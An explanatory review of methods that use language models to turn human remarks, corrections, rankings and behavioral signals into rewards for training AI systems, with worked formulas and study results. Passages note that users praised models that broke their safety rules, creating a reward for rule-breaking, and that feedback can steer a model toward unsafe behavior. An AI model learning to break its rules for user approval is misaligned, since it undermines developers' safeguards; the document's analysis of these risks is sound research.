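# Language models as translators between human feedback and reward functions

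## From human feedback to a trained policy, and where a language model steps in

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its behavior with numbers and adjusting the system so that the scores rise. The system being trained is called the policy, and it might be a controller that picks a robot's next movement or an assistant that picks the next word of a reply. The reward function is the rule that assigns the scores. For a chess program, the rule can be as simple as one point for a win. Most of what people want from a writing assistant or a household robot has no ready-made score, and people usually express those wants by making remarks, fixing mistakes, ranking alternatives and complaining rather than by giving numbers.

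Many training pipelines now use a language model, a neural network that reads and writes text, to turn what a person said or did into something from which a computer can calculate a reward. Training then pushes the policy toward whatever that reward favors, even where the language model mistranslated the person's feedback.

Suppose a user asks a writing assistant to summarize a business proposal, gets a page and a half, and replies, "Too long, and you left out the risks." A colleague would know how to revise the summary, but a training algorithm cannot use the comment until a person or a program turns it into a number for this draft and for the other drafts the assistant might have written.

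### Reward models and preference pairs

One well-tried way around the problem is to ask people for choices instead of sentences. A person reads two responses and picks one, and the recorded choice is called a preference pair. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected 64,832 such comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a neural network, called a reward model, to predict which summary the labelers would pick, then used its output as the reward for training a policy, a second network that wrote summaries. They also penalized the policy for drifting far from its starting point, partly to keep it from writing text unlike the reward model's training data. People preferred summaries from a policy with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared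 with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries.

Predicting choices takes a formula that links scores to picks. Much of this work uses one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For two options A and B with rewards r(A) and r(B), Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024), in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, write it in this form:

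$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

Here P(A ≻ B) is the probability that a person prefers A to B. Suppose a reward model gives a score of 2 to a short draft that covers the risks and 1 to the long draft that omits them. Since e² is about 7.39 and e¹ about 2.72, the predicted chance that the user picks the short draft is 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 73%, because only the difference counts. A difference of 3 gives 95%. Training compares the prediction with the actual pick. The penalty is −ln 0.73, about 0.31, if the user picks the short draft, but rises to −ln 0.27, about 1.31, if the user picks the long one, which leads to a larger correction to the scores.

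The formula can also convert preference rates into score differences. If 73 of 100 people prefer the short draft, the two scores should differ by about 1. If all 100 prefer it, the data put no upper limit on the difference. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Even with unlimited data, error-free comparisons reveal only the order of behaviors, whereas comparisons with Bradley-Terry errors also reveal how far apart their scores are. Recovering these distances requires people to err exactly as the formula assumes, which Skalse and colleagues think unlikely. It also requires an error rate, which a single complaint from one user can't provide.

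### What people supply, and what it leaves unsaid

Comparisons are among the most common kinds of feedback, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), but there are many other raw human signals. A raw human signal is anything a person says, does or chooses that carries information about what they want, before anyone has interpreted it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposed a common way to interpret these signals. The method treats each signal as a choice from a set of options, works out what behavior each option stands for, and assumes that the probability of a person picking an option grows exponentially with its reward. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula again. Often nobody can see which options the person had in mind, so the algorithm has to assume a set.

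Ratings and rankings need little interpretation, but they also explain little. A rating of two stars out of five doesn't show which feature of the draft lowered the score. It also doesn't show what standard the person applied. Jeon and colleagues point to experiments in which people rewarded and punished a learner relative to what they expected of it, so two stars in the first week may not mean the same as two stars in the tenth. A ranking gives the order of the options, but not how far apart they are or the reasons for the order. Developers commonly break rankings into pairs before training, as the review *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes. A ranking also gives no information about what the options have in common. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, a robot crosses a room that has a rug in it. A person who prefers the path around the rug to the path over it reveals something about rugs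 but nothing about the destination, since both paths end there.

With an edit, the person supplies a better version directly. If someone cuts the draft from 600 words to 300 and adds a paragraph on risks, we learn that they prefer the new draft to the old one, but not which changes mattered or whether the new draft is the best possible. A demonstration, such as a summary the user writes from scratch, rules out more reward functions than a comparison does if we assume the user chose it from everything they could have written. That assumption may not hold if, for example, the user was in a hurry. Even when it does, many different reward functions would produce the same demonstration, and it gives little guidance for situations the demonstrator never reached.

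Physically correcting a robot is like editing a text. When a person pushes a robot arm away from a vase, they change only one moment of one movement. The algorithm must infer how the rest of the path should change, and whether the person objected to how close the arm was to the vase or how fast it was moving. Switching the robot off provides even less information, because it shows only that the person preferred stopping to whatever the robot would have done next.

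Unlike a button press, a remark can include reasons. Remarks take longer to collect, though perhaps not by as much as one would expect. Research cited in *RLHF Deciphered* found that labelers needed about three times as long to write feedback as to state a preference. Language also tends to leave out strength and scope, as when "too long" comes without a word count. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, a robot that never moves would obey "Do not go into the water." A human listener rules that reading out because a person who wanted the robot to stand still would have said so.

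*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 141 papers, classes gaze, grimaces and similar reactions as feedback without intention. A camera can record where someone looked, but the person was not trying to evaluate anything, so a system has to guess both which behavior they were reacting to and what they thought of it. Metz and colleagues also suggest that when feedback is optional, as with the thumbs-up button in a chat product, a click marks an unusually good or bad response, and the absence of a click might count as quiet agreement.

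### The interpreting model

What Metz and colleagues call the translation algorithm turns these signals into a reward. It must output a target, which is the behavior the feedback concerns, and a value for that target. The translation can be trivial for a slider or a button. For language, their simple example is a sentiment classifier, which maps a remark to −1, 0 or +1. It would presumably turn "Too long, and you left out the risks" into −1, without recording either complaint.

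A language model can keep more of the content. An interpreting model is a language model that reads raw human signals and outputs something from which a reward can be computed, and the artifact is whatever it outputs. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review from August 2026, describes the process as a chain of three steps:

$$z = M(x, e, D) \qquad r_z = C(z, e) \qquad \pi_z = RL(e, r_z)$$

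The model M takes a task description x, information about the environment e, and feedback or demonstrations D, and produces the artifact z. A compilation step C turns z into a reward function r that a computer can evaluate in that environment. Reinforcement learning then uses r to train a policy π. Developers can evaluate the trained policy, add the results to the model's input, and repeat the process.

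Compilation is often more than a formality. The review describes a "grounding gap" between understanding a task and measuring it. "Keep the object stable" is clear English, but a program has to measure something specific, such as change in orientation, contact force or visible motion. A reward built on any of these could run without error and still fail to capture what the instruction meant, which is one reason the review separates five levels of validity.

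*Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* covers robots, game players and other agents, but not the training of language models themselves. The chain extends fairly easily to a writing assistant, though, and Ye and Benton (2026) tested a very similar one in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*. Their policy was Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, trained to write 1,000-word stories. An expert wrote long critiques of sample stories and scored them. A strong language model then received ten stories, with the expert's critiques and a weaker model's grades, and wrote a grading guide. The weaker model, again Qwen3-8B, used that guide to score new stories, and those scores served as the reward. Ye and Benton produced 20 candidate guides this way and kept the three whose grades best tracked the expert's. Every 50 training steps,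 they collected 100 new expert judgments. If the expert's scores had dropped significantly, they collected new critiques and rewrote the guides.

The method recovered up to 35% of the improvement that training directly on the expert's scores achieved, with roughly a fiftieth of the expert samples. Training on the weak model's grades without the guide recovered 8%. In a parallel experiment, where Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for research projects, training recovered about 35% with the guide and 39% without it. The experiments show that the whole process can run from start to finish and sometimes helps. But because the expert was another language model standing in for a person, they are weak evidence about how well a written guide captures what a human critic meant.

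### Two arrangements that resemble it

Stiennon and colleagues train the reward model directly on human choices, with no other model interpreting them first. Whatever the labelers cared about ends up in the network's weights, not in sentences anyone can read. Newer methods have not displaced this kind of data. In its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists "preference selection" among the jobs that crowd workers do for its models.

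In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model replaces the person who chooses between two responses. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, found that this worked about as well as using human labels for summarization and dialogue. They also had a model score responses directly during training, with no separate reward model. Klissarov and colleagues asked language models which of two moments in a game or a web task showed more progress toward a goal, then trained a reward model on the answers, without any human judgments of the behavior. They compared this with other ways of getting rewards from a language model, including direct scores and reward code, and only this method worked in all four of their test domains.

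*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview, describes the swap as replacing the probability that a human prefers a response with the probability that an AI does. We can then ask whether the model's preferences resemble those of people in general, but not whether it understood a particular person correctly, because no particular person said anything about the responses. The prompt determines whether a model is supplying a preference or translating a person's feedback. A model asked only which of two drafts is better is supplying a preference, while a model that is also given the user's complaint and asked which draft this user would prefer is translating that complaint.

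### One remark, four artifacts

The complaint about the business summary can become any of four kinds of artifact. The most compact is a label or score, such as a −1 that the interpreting model gives the draft. If the assistant has also written a shorter draft with a paragraph on risks, the interpreting model can instead record a preference pair in which the shorter draft is preferred. A reward model can learn from many such pairs using the Bradley-Terry formula.

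Reward code is a small program that computes the number directly:

```
reward = -a * max(0, word_count(draft) - limit)
reward += b * mentions_risks(draft)
```

Someone still has to choose values for `a`, `b` and `limit`, and write the function that decides whether a draft mentions risks.

A preference summary is a short text about what one person wants, in this case "This user wants shorter summaries that state the risks." Because this text is not itself a score, a judge, which is a language model that returns a verdict or score, reads it together with a draft and grades the draft against it.

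A rubric splits the same content into written criteria:

1. The summary is concise.
2. The summary states the main risks of the proposal.

The judge scores the draft on each item, and the scores are combined. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) writes the reward for a request x and a response y as

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, s(c_k, x, y)$$

where s is the score on criterion c_k and w_k is that criterion's weight. With two items, K is 2.

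None of the four artifacts, as shown here, specifies how much extra length a mention of risk justifies. Stiennon and colleagues faced a similar question without a written artifact, and called the balance between a summary's length and coverage an arbitrary decision. Their policies had learned to write longer summaries, and controlling for length lowered people's preference for them over the reference summaries by about 5%.

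## Turning remarks and corrections into labels, scores and weight changes

In the simplest arrangement, an interpreting model reads a description of what someone wants and a record of what the agent did, then answers yes or no. Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Reward Design with Language Models* using GPT-3, which is now many generations old. One program wrote out the result of each game as text, and the prompt combined this text with a description of the game, the user's goal, and the question of whether the result met the goal. Another program converted GPT-3's answer into a reward of 1 or 0.

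The tests covered three kinds of games. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other player rejects the split, both get nothing. The agent had to learn when to reject, for example on behalf of someone who turns down anything below 30%. The matrix games were four classic two-player games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. Their goal was a well-known one, such as equal payoffs, and the prompt gave no examples of it. In DealOrNoDeal, the agent had to bargain over books, hats and balls in a set style, such as stubborn or versatile. The prompt included three sample negotiations, each with a yes-or-no label and a short explanation.

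| Game | Correct rewards, GPT-3 | Correct rewards, baseline | Agent accuracy, GPT-3 reward | Agent accuracy, baseline | Agent accuracy, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | 91% | 67% | 90% | 67% | 100% |
| Matrix games | 61% | 19% | 88% | 54% | 100% |
| DealOrNoDeal | 90% | 50% | 80% | 33% | 84% |

The baseline in the matrix games was GPT-3 without any stated goal. In the other two games, it was a small model trained on the same examples without the explanations. With ten unexplained examples of the Ultimatum Game, GPT-3 and the small model did about equally well. With one example and an explanation, GPT-3 stayed accurate, but its accuracy fell by about 32 percentage points when Kwon and colleagues removed the explanation.

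The researchers defined most of these "users" as exact rules so that they could check the rewards. They also ran a pilot with ten people, who each picked a negotiating style and explained three examples of it. On a five-point scale, they gave an average of 3.7 to the agent trained on their examples and 1.6 to an agent trained on the same examples with the yes and no labels flipped. This is encouraging, but an agent trained to do the opposite is easy to beat. A yes-or-no reward is also crude, because a near miss earns the same 0 as a complete failure.

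### Combining a remark with a physical correction

When a driver steers away from a traffic cone, the car also moves off the center of its lane. A program can't determine from the steering alone whether the driver wants to stay away from cones or to change lanes. A remark made at the same moment can make this clear, and *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for combining the remark with the steering.

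In QuickLAP, the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable things such as speed, distance from cones and position in the lane. Each feature i has a weight θᵢ, and learning what the driver wants means adjusting the weights. After each correction, the system makes two calls to a language model, GPT-4o. Both prompts contain the driver's remark and a list of how much the correction changed each feature. The first call marks each feature as relevant to the remark (r = 1) or not (r = 0). The second proposes a shift μ in each weight and a confidence m between 0 and 1. The new weight is then

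$$\theta_i^{\text{new}} = \theta_i + \frac{\sigma_i^2\,\Delta\Phi_i + \mu_i}{\Lambda_i\,\sigma_i^2 + 1}$$

where ΔΦᵢ is the change that the physical correction made in feature i. The other two quantities come from the language model's output:

$$\sigma_i^2 = k^2\,\frac{(1-m_i)^2}{(\epsilon_1 + m_i)^2} \qquad \Lambda_i = \frac{1}{\alpha\,(r_i + \epsilon_2)}$$

The constants k and α are settings, and the two ε terms are tiny numbers that prevent division by zero. The formula comes from Bayes' rule, which combines prior beliefs with new evidence. Λ measures how firmly the system holds the old weight, and it is very large for features marked irrelevant. σ² measures how noisy the proposed shift is, and it shrinks as confidence rises. The higher the confidence, the more the update follows the remark rather than the steering.

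This example update uses invented numbers, with k and α set to 1 and the tiny constants ignored except where r is 0. The cone feature has a weight of 2.0 and the lane feature 2.5. The driver's correction raises the cone feature by 0.4 and lowers the lane feature by 0.3. The driver also says, "Steer clear of the cone."

The language model marks only the cone as relevant and proposes a shift of 1.5 with a confidence of 0.8. Then σ² = (0.2/0.8)² = 0.0625, and Λ is 1. The cone weight changes by (0.0625 × 0.4 + 1.5) / 1.0625, which is about 1.44. For the lane feature, Λ is around a million, so its weight barely changes.

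If the driver says only "Be careful," the model marks both features as relevant. For the cone, it outputs a proposed shift of 0.5 with a confidence of 0.3, which makes σ² about 5.44 and the change (5.44 × 0.4 + 0.5) / 6.44, or 0.42. For the lane, it outputs a proposed shift of 0 with a confidence of 0.2, which makes σ² 16 and the change (16 × −0.3) / 17, or −0.28.

| Invented example | Cone weight | Lane weight |
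|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| After steering alone | 2.40 | 2.20 |
| After steering and "Be careful" | 2.42 | 2.22 |
| After steering and "Steer clear of the cone" | 3.44 | 2.50 |

The car learns nearly the same weights from the vague remark as from no remark, and in both cases it wrongly lowers its estimate of how much the driver cares about staying in lane.

In the simulated driving tests, even vague remarks helped more than they do in this example. The error in the learned weights averaged 0.51 with steering alone, 0.28 with "Be careful" and 0.17 with "Steer clear of the cone." The error fell only to between 0.37 and 0.39 with the language model's relevance marks but not its proposed shifts.

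In these simulations, a language-only version, which used the language model's shift and left the steering out of the formula, did about as well as the full method. It did worse than the full method with 15 non-expert drivers, because people said things like "move to the right lane," which matches none of the features directly. One participant in the user studies told the robot to "stay away" from an obstacle while steering toward it. The full method had significantly lower error than steering alone or the language-only version. However, the researchers had shown each driver the behavior to teach, so the study measured how well people could convey a given target rather than a preference of their own.

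The method assumes that the proposed shifts are right on average and that the confidence scores are informative. Abi Nader and colleagues did not test these assumptions directly, but as a safeguard they limited each shift to five times the change that the steering made in that feature. As a result, if a driver mentions puddles while making a correction that doesn't alter the distance to any puddle, the remark doesn't affect the puddle weight.

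QuickLAP also needs someone to list the features in advance. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) relaxes this requirement by having a language model edit the list based on the user's remarks. When a user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the model adds distance from the laptop as a feature, broadens it to all electronics, and removes an irrelevant feature about a bowl. The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations. In a 12-person study, participants rated this method above two alternatives for understanding their intent.

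The broadening step relies on common sense, which, according to the paper, "breaks down for personal or counterintuitive" preferences. If someone worries about the laptop only because it is borrowed, the robot would also keep its distance from their old calculator. The method also ignores how strongly people feel, so "stay even further away from the laptop" has no effect once the laptop is on the list.

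### Classifying follow-up messages

Chat products collect remarks without asking for them. A user who gets a poor summary will often write "Too long, and you left out the risks." Users press thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons much less often. About 1–3% of users do so, according to research cited in a 2026 study of mouse movements by Chang, Gomez and colleagues.

Theory also supports using what people write instead of just whether they were pleased. In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026) considered a learner that must find a hidden sequence of L reasoning steps, with S options for each step. They measured difficulty by how long a series of attempts can keep revealing something new about the reward. If feedback reveals only whether the whole sequence is right, difficulty grows as Sᴸ. If it points to the first wrong step, difficulty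 grows as S × L, and if it also corrects that step, difficulty grows only as L. With ten options and five steps, these are 100,000, 50 and 5. The proof assumes that the learner can interpret the feedback and that the feedback, on average, fits the truth at least as well as any alternative. Both assumptions are hard to meet with real chat logs.

One approach is to sort follow-up messages into types. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. Of all user messages, 27% opened a conversation and 40% made a new request. Another 27% repeated a request with feedback, 5% repeated one without feedback, and 1% expressed satisfaction. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages repeated a request with feedback.

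These shares depend on a broad definition of feedback. One user asked what wearing a hood signified in a fictional world, then asked how different social classes there would see it. Jin and colleagues count the second question as feedback on the first answer, but it could just as well be a new question. Their prompt also gives the classifier the user's two messages but not the answer between them.

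Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, checked this kind of sorting against human labels. They annotated every follow-up message in 109 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, which contains logs from a site where visitors compare models. The annotators agreed substantially on which messages contained feedback, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.70. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, found 36% of the feedback messages, and 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback. A training set built from its labels would have missed most of the feedback, though today's models would probably do better.

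Once a message has a label, the easiest way to use it is to reinforce answers that drew praise and discourage answers that drew complaints. Liu and colleagues got mixed results with this method, and in some cases it made the model worse. Part of the problem is that many of the prompts that led to praise in the LMSYS logs were attempts to get around a model's safety rules, and users praised the model when it complied. Even a classifier that labeled this praise perfectly could therefore create a reward for breaking the rules.

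### Rewriting the answer

A score of −1 doesn't record the content of a complaint. A developer can keep that content by having a language model rewrite the answer in light of the follow-up, then recording a preference pair in which the rewrite beats the original. Jin and colleagues built such pairs from WildChat using the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained the same model on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones without a separate reward model.

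They also had the model use each user's past messages to write a "persona" of up to five points about how that person likes the assistant to respond. In a sample of 5,000 users, 60% preferred expert-level answers and 24% preferred beginner-level ones, according to their personas, while 50% preferred long, informative answers and 36% preferred concise ones. Training used the personas alongside the rewrites. For requests that had no follow-up, a reward model given the persona scored 64 candidate answers, and the best and worst became a preference pair. A persona is a basic preference summary, and other methods train a model specifically to write such summaries.

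A stronger OpenAI model, o3, compared the trained model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones, using a persona to imitate each user's judgment. Before training, Llama won 32.5% of the comparisons. Training on the rewrites raised this to 52.0%. Training on new answers that Llama wrote without seeing the follow-up or the earlier answer raised it to 46.3%, so the users' remarks accounted for perhaps six points of the 19.5-point gain. Ten human judges also preferred the model trained on rewrites to the original Llama 72.6% of the time.

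There are two reasons to be careful with these numbers. First, the o3 judge wrote its own persona of each user with the same kind of prompt, so if language models tend to misread people in the same way, the test would not reveal it. Second, the users had been responding to ChatGPT, but the researchers replaced ChatGPT's answers in the training data with new ones from Llama to avoid training on another company's outputs. Some complaints may therefore refer to faults that the replacement answers don't have.

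### Comparing the model with and without the follow-up

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, skip both the label and the rewrite. Their method takes the answer the user already received and computes how likely the model was to write each token (a word or part of a word). It then adds the user's follow-up to the prompt, as a "future user message" to guide the answer, and computes the probabilities again. The score for each token is the log-ratio of the two:

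$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Here π is the policy, the model being trained; yᵢ is the token; y with the subscript <i is the part of the answer before it; x is the conversation so far; and o is the follow-up. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. The policy also serves as the interpreting model, and the artifact it produces is a list of scores, one per token.

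In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model replies "YES, water is wet," and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." To use invented numbers, suppose the model originally gave the comma after "YES" a probability of 0.60, and that this drops to 0.03 with the complaint in the prompt. The comma's score is ln(0.03/0.60), or about −3.0. If the probability of "YES" rises from 0.70 to 0.90, its score is about +0.25. Training would then teach the model to keep the "YES" and stop there. A single −1 for the whole answer would have penalized the correct "YES" too.

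The same calculation gives scores near zero when the follow-up is unrelated to the answer, as when a user gets help with an email and then asks for 27 × 4, so there is less need to sort messages first. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3-8B on about 14,000 conversations chosen for signs of feedback. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and the model improved slightly on four other measures. With randomly chosen conversations, the AlpacaEval win rate still rose to 50.7%, but the score on difficult math and coding prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

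The method worked much faster for individual users. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, a smaller model beat its original version more than 85% of the time. Another language model played the user and judged the answers, so its feedback was probably more consistent than a real person's.

All of this depends on how well the model interprets the complaint. If it interprets "too long" as a request to cut the risks section, the scores will penalize that section, and there will be no written interpretation where someone could spot the mistake.

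### When the content of feedback helps

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of a complaint improves training. They collected answers that had drawn complaints and had GPT-4o-mini write two kinds of replacement, one based only on the user's original request and the other based also on the old answer and the complaint. They then trained two older open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate one kind or the other. They tested the trained models on MTBench, a set of 80 short questions written by researchers, and on 500 longer requests from real users in WildBench.

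| Model and source of conversations | MTBench, request only | MTBench, with complaint | WildBench, request only | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna-7B, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral-7B, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral-7B, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Seeing the complaint helped on MTBench in three of the four cases and hurt on WildBench in all four. Liu and colleagues suggest that training on a model's past failures may help with easy questions but not hard ones. Another possible reason they give is that WildBench requests may already state what the user wants, so a model trained to guess unspoken wishes follows them less closely.

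The second explanation seems more likely to me, given how the data works and how the training is set up.

Suppose one user asks for a summary, then complains that it is too long. The model learns to give a short summary in response to the original request, which never mentioned length. The next user who makes the same request may want a longer one.

Jin and colleagues' results fit this reading. Their rewrites beat answers written without the follow-up by about six points when the judge was given a persona of the user. On two general benchmarks, the advantage shrank to about one point or less (35.2 against 34.7 on the length-adjusted version of AlpacaEval, and 51.2 against 50.0 on Arena-Hard). A remark carries information about the person who made it, and much of its value may disappear when training applies it to everyone. The two studies also differ in other ways, including training method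 and data filtering, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Predicting preferences from mouse and eye movements

Some feedback signals don't involve language. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded 59 online workers as they asked chatbots 1,336 multi-turn questions about topics of their choice. About ten times a second, the website logged the mouse position and a webcam-based estimate of where the person was looking. In about half of the tasks, the workers saw two answers side by side and marked the one they preferred.

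The researchers then trained a random forest, a predictor that combines many decision trees, on features such as how far down each answer a person got and how long they spent on it. The random forest picked the preferred answer 64% of the time, compared with 55% for a reward model that read only the text and about 50% for guessing. Its accuracy was 63% without the gaze data and 61% without the mouse data. The mouse data was especially informative for long answers, probably because people had to move the mouse to scroll through them.

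The 64% accuracy may be a little high because Chang and colleagues picked the 50 most useful features using all of their data, including the parts they later used for testing. With every feature included, accuracy was 61%.

They also used the predictions to train eight small language models. Another language model scored the models' answers on a ten-point scale. Training with predictions from mouse movements and basic text features improved the answers by 0.35 points, compared with 0.12 for predictions from the text alone.

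No model interprets these signals in words, so a model's assumptions about what people usually want can't affect the feedback at that stage. But the predictor has learned that people tend to finish the answers they like, and it can't distinguish someone who reads to the end with interest from someone who is still looking for the risks. Its output also includes no explanation that a user could correct. Users may not even know that they are giving feedback, and the researchers warn that their results could encourage companies to track people without consent.

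### Developer rules inside the translation

The prompts that turn remarks into rewards also contain instructions from the developer. When Jin and colleagues ask the model for a rewrite, they tell it to follow safety and ethical guidelines "even if the user suggests otherwise" and not to make the answer much longer unless the user explicitly asks for that.

The safety rule makes sense, since people in the LMSYS logs often praised a model for breaking its rules. But it also means that the preferred answer in a pair may not be what the user asked for. If a user requests something the guidelines forbid, the rewrite will leave it out and still be labeled the better answer. The length rule affects more ordinary requests. Someone who writes "you left out the risks" has not explicitly asked for a longer summary, so the model has to add the risks and cut something else, which the user may have wanted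 to keep.

Jin and colleagues also filter out rewrites that a reward model scores below the original answer, along with other pairs that look low in quality. They say the discarded material includes harmful feedback and signals "misaligned with common expectations." Training improved their user-based score by 2.5 points without the filter and 23.4 points with it. The filter removes a lot of noise, but it could also remove feedback from people with unusual tastes.

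The log-ratio method has no such rules by default. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that it can't tell well-meant feedback from an attempt to steer the model toward unsafe behavior, and they suggest adding principles to the prompt that contains the follow-up. The token scores would then reflect both the developer's principles and the user's complaint, with no record of how much each contributed.

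## Reward functions written as code

A language model that writes a reward function as code interprets human feedback before training starts. The program then scores every moment of the policy's behavior without calling the language model again. It always gives the same behavior the same score, and anyone who knows the programming language can read it. People have long written such programs by hand, mostly by trial and error. *EUREKA* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they worked this way, and 89% said their rewards were suboptimal.

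### From a task description to a program

The language model needs a description of what the person wants and of what the program can measure. In *TEXT2REWARD* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), the person states the goal in a sentence such as "push the chair to the marked position". The model also gets an outline of the environment, written as Python classes, that lists the objects, their properties and the available functions. Ma and colleagues instead give the model parts of the simulator's source code, leaving out any existing reward function.

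The model writes the reward function in Python. Another program runs it and returns any error messages to the model for a new attempt. In Xie and colleagues' tests, this cut the error rate from 10% to nearly zero. But it only catches code that crashes. It doesn't test whether the code measures what the instruction meant (semantic validity) or whether the trained policy behaves as intended (behavioral validity).

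One of Ma and colleagues' examples shows how much can go wrong in code that runs. A simulated robot hand has to turn an object to a target orientation. After some rounds of revision, the reward looked like this, in simplified form:

```
rotation = exp(-30 * rotation_error)
distance = exp(-10 * fingertip_distance)
penalty  = exp(-5 * (spin - 0.5)) if spin > 0.5 else 0
reward   = 0.5 * rotation + 0.3 * distance - 0.2 * penalty
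```

An earlier version added the distance between the fingertips and the object directly to the reward, so it rewarded the hand for staying away from the object. The revision fixed that but added a penalty for spinning too fast that shrinks as the spin increases. The penalty is exp(−0.5), or 0.61, at a spin of 0.6, which is just over the limit, but only exp(−5), or 0.007, at 1.5. This term is named `angular_velocity_penalty` in the original code, and someone reading quickly would probably accept it.

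### Fixed templates and free-form code

One way to prevent such mistakes is to let the model set numbers but not write formulas. In *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (2023), a language model first fills in an English template that describes the robot's motion. In a second call, a language model turns the description into code that can only call human-written reward functions and set their parameters. For a robot dog, the code might set a target height for the torso. The model can still pick a bad height, but it can't write a height penalty with the wrong sign. It can also only reward things that someone has written a function for.

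That last limit mattered in comparisons with free-form code. When Xie and colleagues adapted the template method to a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, it worked on only two of them. It could not describe an office chair, for instance, because the simulator represents the chair's surface as a cloud of points and the template handles single points. Ma and colleagues found that templates did about as well as free-form code on simple tasks like balancing a pole but fell far behind on tasks with robot hands, even though the team had built the template's functions from pieces of the human-written rewards. But neither comparison used the method exactly as designed. The original passed its rewards to a planner with a model of the robot's physics, while both teams used reinforcement learning.

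Both free-form systems used the March 2023 version of GPT-4. Text2Reward (Xie et al.) matched or beat expert-written rewards on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks. Eureka (Ma et al.) beat expert-written rewards on 83% of 29 tasks involving ten kinds of robot. Coding models have improved a great deal in the three years since, so these results are out of date, but later systems still build on Eureka's method.

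### Eureka's loop and where people can enter it

Eureka treats the model's first attempt as a draft and improves it by trial:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions for the task.
2. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on each one in a fast simulator.
3. A separate task score, called the fitness function F, picks the best policy. For the robot-hand tasks, F is simply whether the policy succeeded.
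4. A program reports how F and each component of the best reward changed during training.
5. GPT-4 reads the best reward function and the report, then writes 16 new functions.

Ma and colleagues ran five rounds of this and repeated the whole search five times, for a total of 400 reward functions per task. The component report helps because F alone doesn't show why a reward function failed. If the report shows that the rotation term never rises during training, for example, the model can rescale it. When the report contained only F, the average score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%.

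People influence the loop most through F, which determines which reward functions are kept. In Ma and colleagues' tests, F came with the benchmark tasks. A person can also write a first reward function for the model to revise. On the tasks where Ma and colleagues tried this, the revised reward outperformed both the human's original and the one Eureka produced without it, even when the original was poor. They suggest that people usually know which variables matter but are less good at combining them into a reward.

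The last way to add human feedback is to replace the automatic report with a person's comments. Ma and colleagues used written comments to teach a simulated humanoid to run, then showed 20 people videos of this runner and the one from Eureka's usual search. A large majority preferred the runner trained with comments, although it was slower. Its gait was safer and more stable, which the person had asked for and F did not measure.

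Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, have language models write the task score as well as the reward. Their system did about as well as Eureka or better without a human-made metric, but the average candidate failed, and it needed several runs to find good ones. A model that misreads the task can also put the same mistake in both the reward and the score used to test it.

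### Ranking videos of trained policies

Many tasks have no obvious F. *ICPL* (Yu, Tan et al., 2025) replaces it with a person who watches videos. In each round, a language model writes six reward functions, reinforcement learning trains a policy on each, and the person picks the best and worst of the six resulting videos. The model then writes six more functions after receiving the reward functions behind those two videos, the values of their components during training, and a description of how the functions picked as best have changed from round to round.

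Picking the best of six videos takes five comparisons, and picking the worst of the other five takes four. Over five rounds that makes 45, and choosing an overall winner takes four more, for a total of 49.

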